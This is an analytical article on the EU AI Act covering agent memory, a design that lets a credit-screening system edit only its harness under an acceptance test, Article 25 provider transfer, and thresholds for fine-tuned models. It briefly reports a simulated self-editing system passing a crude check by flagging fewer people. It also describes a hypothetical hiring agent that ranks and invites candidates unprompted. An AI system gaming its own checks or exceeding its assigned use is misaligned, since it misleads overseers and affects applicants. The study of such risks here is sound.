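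*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that what government frameworks call "memory" and "learning" in agents is stored text that software inserts into the model's prompt. It objects that rules treating this as learning could require recertification when the system has not changed at all. The technical description is right for many products, but the AI Act regulates systems, not just models, and stored text that shapes every answer can reasonably be considered part of the system.

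An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) supports this view. The experimenters let an agent's behaviour shift and then restored its original visible instructions. The behaviour did not return to the baseline, because the agent's persistent memory preserved the shift. The experiment was deliberately small and gives no general rate for the effect, but it shows that a provider who restores a system's earlier instructions does not necessarily return the system to its earlier state.

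### Limiting what a system can change

A provider can make such changes predictable by fixing in advance what the system may alter. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, applies this to software that screens credit applicants. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the system may edit only its "harness", which consists of the instructions, the rules for using tools and the choice of ready-made checks. Each proposed edit must pass an automatic test, and the system logs the result before the edit goes live.

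The test uses past cases. Let *b* be the number of errors the edit removes, *c* the number it introduces, and *n* the number of cases in which that type of error is possible. The improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval must be above zero. The edit must also not cause errors in more than 0.5 per cent of the cases that the current version gets right.

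Akhtyamov simulated changes in how a supervisor interprets the rule on company ownership. The old rule flags anyone with a stake of at least 25 per cent in the first company of an ownership chain. One new interpretation multiplies the stakes along the chain, so someone who owns half of a company that owns 40 per cent of the next has a 20 per cent stake in the second company. Under the old rule, the system therefore flags too many people. One proposed edit ignored official designations, such as a listing by an authority. Among 4,561 harmless cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, lowering the false-alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points. But it also made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong, or 12.9 per cent, so it failed the test. The system later replaced the ownership check with one that multiplies the stakes, which lowered the false-alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and made only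 0.31 per cent of correct answers wrong.

Over 90 runs, the test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on cases held back for checking. Akhtyamov also tried a cruder rule that accepted any edit that reduced visible errors. This rule accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 runs the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the people it should have flagged. This happened because analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5 per cent of cleared ones, so a system that stops flagging people appears to improve.

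The test can also be too strict. It rejected the correct repair throughout half of the runs under the most severe version of the ownership change. Doubling the tolerance to 1 per cent fixed this without letting harmful edits through.

These results reflect the design of the test more than the behavior of real agents. The data were synthetic, a simple program with random errors stood in for the language model, and the library of checks already contained the right answer. The finding of no harmful edits is also weak, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the test cases and the held-back cases came from the same stream. The contrast with the cruder rule is more informative.

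Akhtyamov presents the design as a way to satisfy Article 43(4), since a provider can write the permitted edits and the test into its documentation before sale. This is persuasive for the edits but less so for performance, because someone has to re-mark the past cases whenever the supervisor's interpretation changes. When Akhtyamov kept the old markings, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the correct repair. The system can therefore adapt only if people rewrite its standard of correctness after the initial assessment. A careful provider would specify in its plan who may rewrite that standard and who checks the new version.

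The problem of small updates adding up also arises here, because the test compares each edit with the version in use at the time. Up to four edits were accepted in a single run, and each could in principle make 0.5 per cent of correct answers wrong. The design also does not protect against an outside supplier changing the model that the harness uses.

### Using version records to justify a decision

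The Act does not require a provider to write down why it decided against a new assessment. This is surprising, since a provider that considers an Annex III system not to be high-risk has to document its reasons. The technical documentation required by Annex IV nevertheless contains most of what a provider would need:

| Annex IV | What the file must contain | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | The system's version and its relation to earlier ones; versions of relevant software | Shows exactly what changed |
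| Point 2(f) | Pre-determined changes and the measures that maintain compliance | Shows what the provider planned |
| Point 2(g) | Test methods and results, with dated and signed reports | Shows whether the new version stayed within the limits |
| Point 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Shows whether small changes have added up |
| Point 9 | The plan for monitoring after sale | Shows how the provider would notice drift |

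In its note on the March update of the hypothetical triage model, the provider would identify the new version and its predecessor, and cite the part of the plan that allows monthly retraining. It would then compare the results, overall and for each age group, with the declared minimums. It should also confirm that the model is still for adults only and that no connected system depends on the model's old scores. For an agent with memory, the record of a version has to include the stored memory as well as the model and its instructions.

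A plan dated before the update is much stronger evidence that the provider foresaw the change than an explanation written after a complaint. Test results for the originally assessed version are equally important, because without them nobody can measure the total change. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum period for the system's automatic logs is only six months. Slow drift can easily take longer than six months, so a provider should keep regular summaries of the logs with the documentation.

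Providers of certain biometric systems, which a notified body assesses under Annex VII, must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate is enough. For most other Annex III uses, the provider makes this decision itself, and an authority may see its reasoning only if it asks for the file.

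## When someone who changes or fine-tunes a system becomes its provider

Customers, resellers and consultants also change AI systems, often without the original provider's knowledge. Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when such a change makes them the provider. Older product law likewise treats whoever substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer.

### Three routes

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

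1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. General-purpose systems such as chat assistants are expressly included.

The first route requires no technical change. A staffing agency that sells a vendor's CV-ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract. The Act does not provide for such contracts under the other two routes.

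On the second route, a customer needs to know which changes the vendor planned. The customer has usually not seen the initial conformity assessment, but Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions for use to list any pre-determined changes. A retailer thinking of retraining the tool should therefore check those instructions first.

### What each side owes

A deployer's duties are fairly light. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. A new provider must meet all the obligations in Article 16, including a quality management system, technical documentation, the conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking. A retailer that becomes a provider may therefore need evidence about training data it has never seen.

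Under Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but remains responsible for the copies it sold to everyone else. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2024 text required "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access" without explaining either, and in June 2026 Schnurr asked for guidance on what they cover.

The Digital Omnibus partly answered this question a month later. In the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, the original provider must, where relevant, hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. The Act still protects trade secrets, so the original and new providers may well argue over how much documentation is enough.

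The original provider may not know that it owes this help. Schnurr finds that a modifier has no direct duty to notify the original provider. New providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, but the original provider would have to search for the entry. A company with thousands of online customers may be unable to monitor what they all do with its system. It could keep sending automatic updates to a system that is now someone else's responsibility, and any of those updates could invalidate the new provider's tests. A contract requiring each side to tell the other about changes would prevent most of these problems.

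### Forbidding high-risk use

The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. On its wording, this exclusion applies only to the third route, because a system that is already high-risk cannot be changed into a high-risk one. The developer of a general assistant can therefore use the exclusion, but the vendor of a CV-ranking tool cannot, because that tool is already high-risk.

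The exclusion is carelessly drafted because it disapplies all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Taken literally, it would leave a developer that forbids high-risk use as a provider of the converted system. The legislators can hardly have meant this, because the rest of the exclusion mentions only cooperation and documentation.

Article 25(4) is a more serious problem. Anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service that becomes part of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with that system's provider, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. As Schnurr points out, this paragraph has no exclusion for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. A developer with no obligations under Article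 25(2) could therefore still have to provide much the same help under Article 25(4).

The best way to reconcile the two paragraphs is probably that a supplier that has effectively forbidden high-risk use need not make an agreement with a customer who ignores the ban. Otherwise the exclusion would achieve very little. But Article 25(4) applies to whatever is "used or integrated" in a high-risk system and does not mention the supplier's consent. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of things supplied but did not resolve the conflict.

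### A general-purpose assistant in the personnel department

Schnurr tests the third route on a chat assistant that is built on a large language model and isn't sold as high-risk. In the first version, a company uses the assistant to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company has become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose.

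The company could also be seen as having developed a new system of its own, with the assistant as a component. It would be the provider on either view, but the developer's duties might differ. If the company converted the assistant, Article 25(2) applies, and the developer's ban on high-risk use can relieve it of duties under that provision. If the assistant is a component, the developer falls under Article 25(4), where a ban may not have that effect.

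In the second version, the company licenses the assistant for all its employees. Recruiters still rank candidates themselves but use it to summarise CVs, and some start asking it for systematic comparisons of skills and experience. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. Intended purpose depends on the *provider's* materials, which a recruiter's question does not change, so the recruiter might merely be misusing the assistant. If management issues a guide telling recruiters to compare candidates this way, a change of purpose is much easier to establish. A company that knows about the practice and lets it continue is an intermediate case, and it should not escape the rules just because it wrote nothing down.

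Unlike a high-risk tool, the assistant never had an initial assessment to compare the new use with. Nobody recorded how evenly it treated men and women before recruiters began relying on it, so nobody can measure what has changed, and it is not obvious when it became high-risk. The third route avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether the purpose is now high-risk, whatever the size of the change, but someone must still decide what the purpose is.

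Schnurr adds the example of a university where teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. If supporting work like this were enough to make someone a provider, a great many ordinary users would qualify. Schnurr warns that this would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

In the last version, the assistant can plan and use other software. Suppose a manager tells it to fill a vacancy, and it opens the applicant files, ranks the candidates and invites three to interview, although nobody decided to use it for recruitment screening. Schnurr considers the third route poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. Nannini and colleagues class agents that screen CVs as high-risk, but they report that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had published no guidance specifically on agents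 by early 2026. Meanwhile, the company can avoid the problem by denying the agent access to applicant files.

### The draft guidelines on high-risk classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would move some of this responsibility back to the assistant's developer. If the developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

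Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or advertising promote it. For this reason, *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, advises companies to check their marketing and technical documents. A developer that bans recruitment in its terms but advertises "compare applicants in seconds" would probably fail the test. It would also have difficulty relying on the exclusion in Article 25(2), because it has not clearly specified the limit.

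The draft also makes the recruiters' comparisons look riskier for the company. Simon and colleagues report that the Commission counts analysing CVs to produce suitability scores as recruitment, even if a human makes the final decision. A plain summary might still qualify for the Act's exception for preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, for agents, the draft covers connected systems whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the hiring agent but does not settle whether the developer or the employer is its provider. The Commission's general section on third parties only restates the three routes and leaves the details to separate guidelines on Article 25, which are in preparation.

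The consultation ran until 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for the final version, but as of early December the guidelines still appear to be in draft. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

### Modifying a model

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is not an AI system on its own, but it becomes part of one when somebody adds, for example, an interface and instructions. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which may have different providers. The model's provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, have further duties.

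The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 on GPAI models explain when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider, which Article 25 does not determine. According to Schnurr's summary, the modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as an indicator. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

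Developers often keep their compute secret. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the figure, it uses one third of a fixed number instead. That number is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for an ordinary GPAI model, the level at which the Commission generally starts to regard a model as general-purpose. The earlier working paper had suggested 10²² rather than 10²³, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

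A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. Take an invented model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table shows how much text a company would have to use when fine-tuning all the parameters of a model this size to reach each threshold.

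| Original compute | Threshold for the modification | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion tokens |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion tokens |

For an ordinary model of this size, the developer's secrecy lowers the threshold by a factor of about 63. This burdens the modifier, who has no control over what the developer discloses.

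### Why a small fine-tune can still matter

Suppose a vendor has built a CV-ranking system on this model and had the system assessed. A retailer then fine-tunes the model on 400,000 of its own past applications, each about 500 tokens long. Training on these 200 million tokens takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The first threshold is 25,000 times higher and the second is about 400 times higher, so the retailer is far from becoming the provider of a new model.

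But past managers often rejected people with career breaks, and the fine-tuned model has learned to do the same. The system now shortlists 72 per cent of qualified women, down from 80 per cent and below the 77 per cent minimum set in the vendor's assessment. If the vendor had not planned for this retraining, the retailer has made a substantial modification and is now the provider of a high-risk *system*. The compute test concerns how much the model as a whole has changed, whereas Article 25 depends on how the change affects one regulated use.

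Conversely, a company could pass the compute threshold without creating a high-risk system, for example by training the same model on six trillion tokens of fiction to make it better at writing novels.

Someone who modifies a model beyond the threshold may still avoid a model provider's duties if they use it only internally. Schnurr points to Recital 97 of the Act, which limits this exception to cases where the internal processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others, people's rights are not affected, and the model does not have systemic risk. A model that ranks job applicants would be unlikely to qualify because it affects the applicants' rights.

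### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct approach of testing the original and modified models and measuring how differently they behave. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published this external study, which does not represent the Commission's position.

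Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score each model in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences. In an invented example, if the original model scores 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and the modified one 3.2, 2.5, 3.6 and 3.5, the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.6. An alternative is to take only the largest difference, here 0.4. They prefer the sum because it counts every change, and because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. This would suit a model that its developer alters in many small steps, although later changes in the opposite direction would partly cancel earlier ones.

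The second method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, known as CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on about 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its final choice.

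The two methods can give different results. A modified model might get as many questions right as before, but different ones, so its profile would stay the same while κ fell. The profile is better at detecting broad changes, and κ can detect narrow ones if the tester chooses the right questions. With general test questions, neither would be much use for the retailer's CV-ranking system. The fine-tuned model may reason as well as before but treat career breaks differently, which only a test on job applications would reveal.

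The study includes no experiments and sets no threshold for either method, because Pacchiardi and colleagues regard that as a policy choice. They argue that compute is an unreliable substitute for testing because fine-tuning methods use very different amounts of it, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, can also alter its behaviour without further training. They propose altering several models by different amounts, for example by storing them at eight, six and four bits per parameter, and testing each version to find out whether easily obtained measures can predict such effects.

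They also doubt that a provider can set reliable limits in advance on how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique for this and do not expect one soon. A vendor that wants to let customers fine-tune its high-risk system would therefore do better to require tests, as with a replacement model, than to approve a certain amount of training.

### Should the modifier carry the duties?

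The case for placing duties on modifiers is that they choose the new data and the new use, and often only they know about either. The vendor of the CV-ranking system had never visited the retailer and could not have tested for its managers' habits. If the duties stayed with the vendor, it would have to police every customer or forbid all changes.

However, modifiers are often small and know little about how the original developer trained the model. Schnurr argues that a broad reading of substantial modification would discourage both deployers and providers from improving their systems. A retailer that notices unfair results might not correct them if doing so meant taking on all the provider obligations in Article 16. The original developer, which has the most information and usually the most money, could also escape responsibility because a customer made a fairly small change.

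Recital 109 in the Act's preamble, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, limits the obligations of someone who modifies a model to the modification itself. The modifier could meet them, for instance, by adding details of the new training data to the existing documentation. Article 25 contains no such limit for high-risk systems, and the new provider is responsible for the whole system. The Blue Guide's rule that a modifier need not repeat tests on unaffected aspects would reduce the work, but only if the original provider shares its test results.

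The argument for placing these duties on the modifier is therefore much stronger where the original provider has to cooperate. It is weakest where a company converts a general assistant to a high-risk use that the developer has validly forbidden, because the company is then responsible for the whole system and may have no right to the information it needs. But the company chose to ignore the ban, and the sensible course is to build on a system whose developer permits the use.
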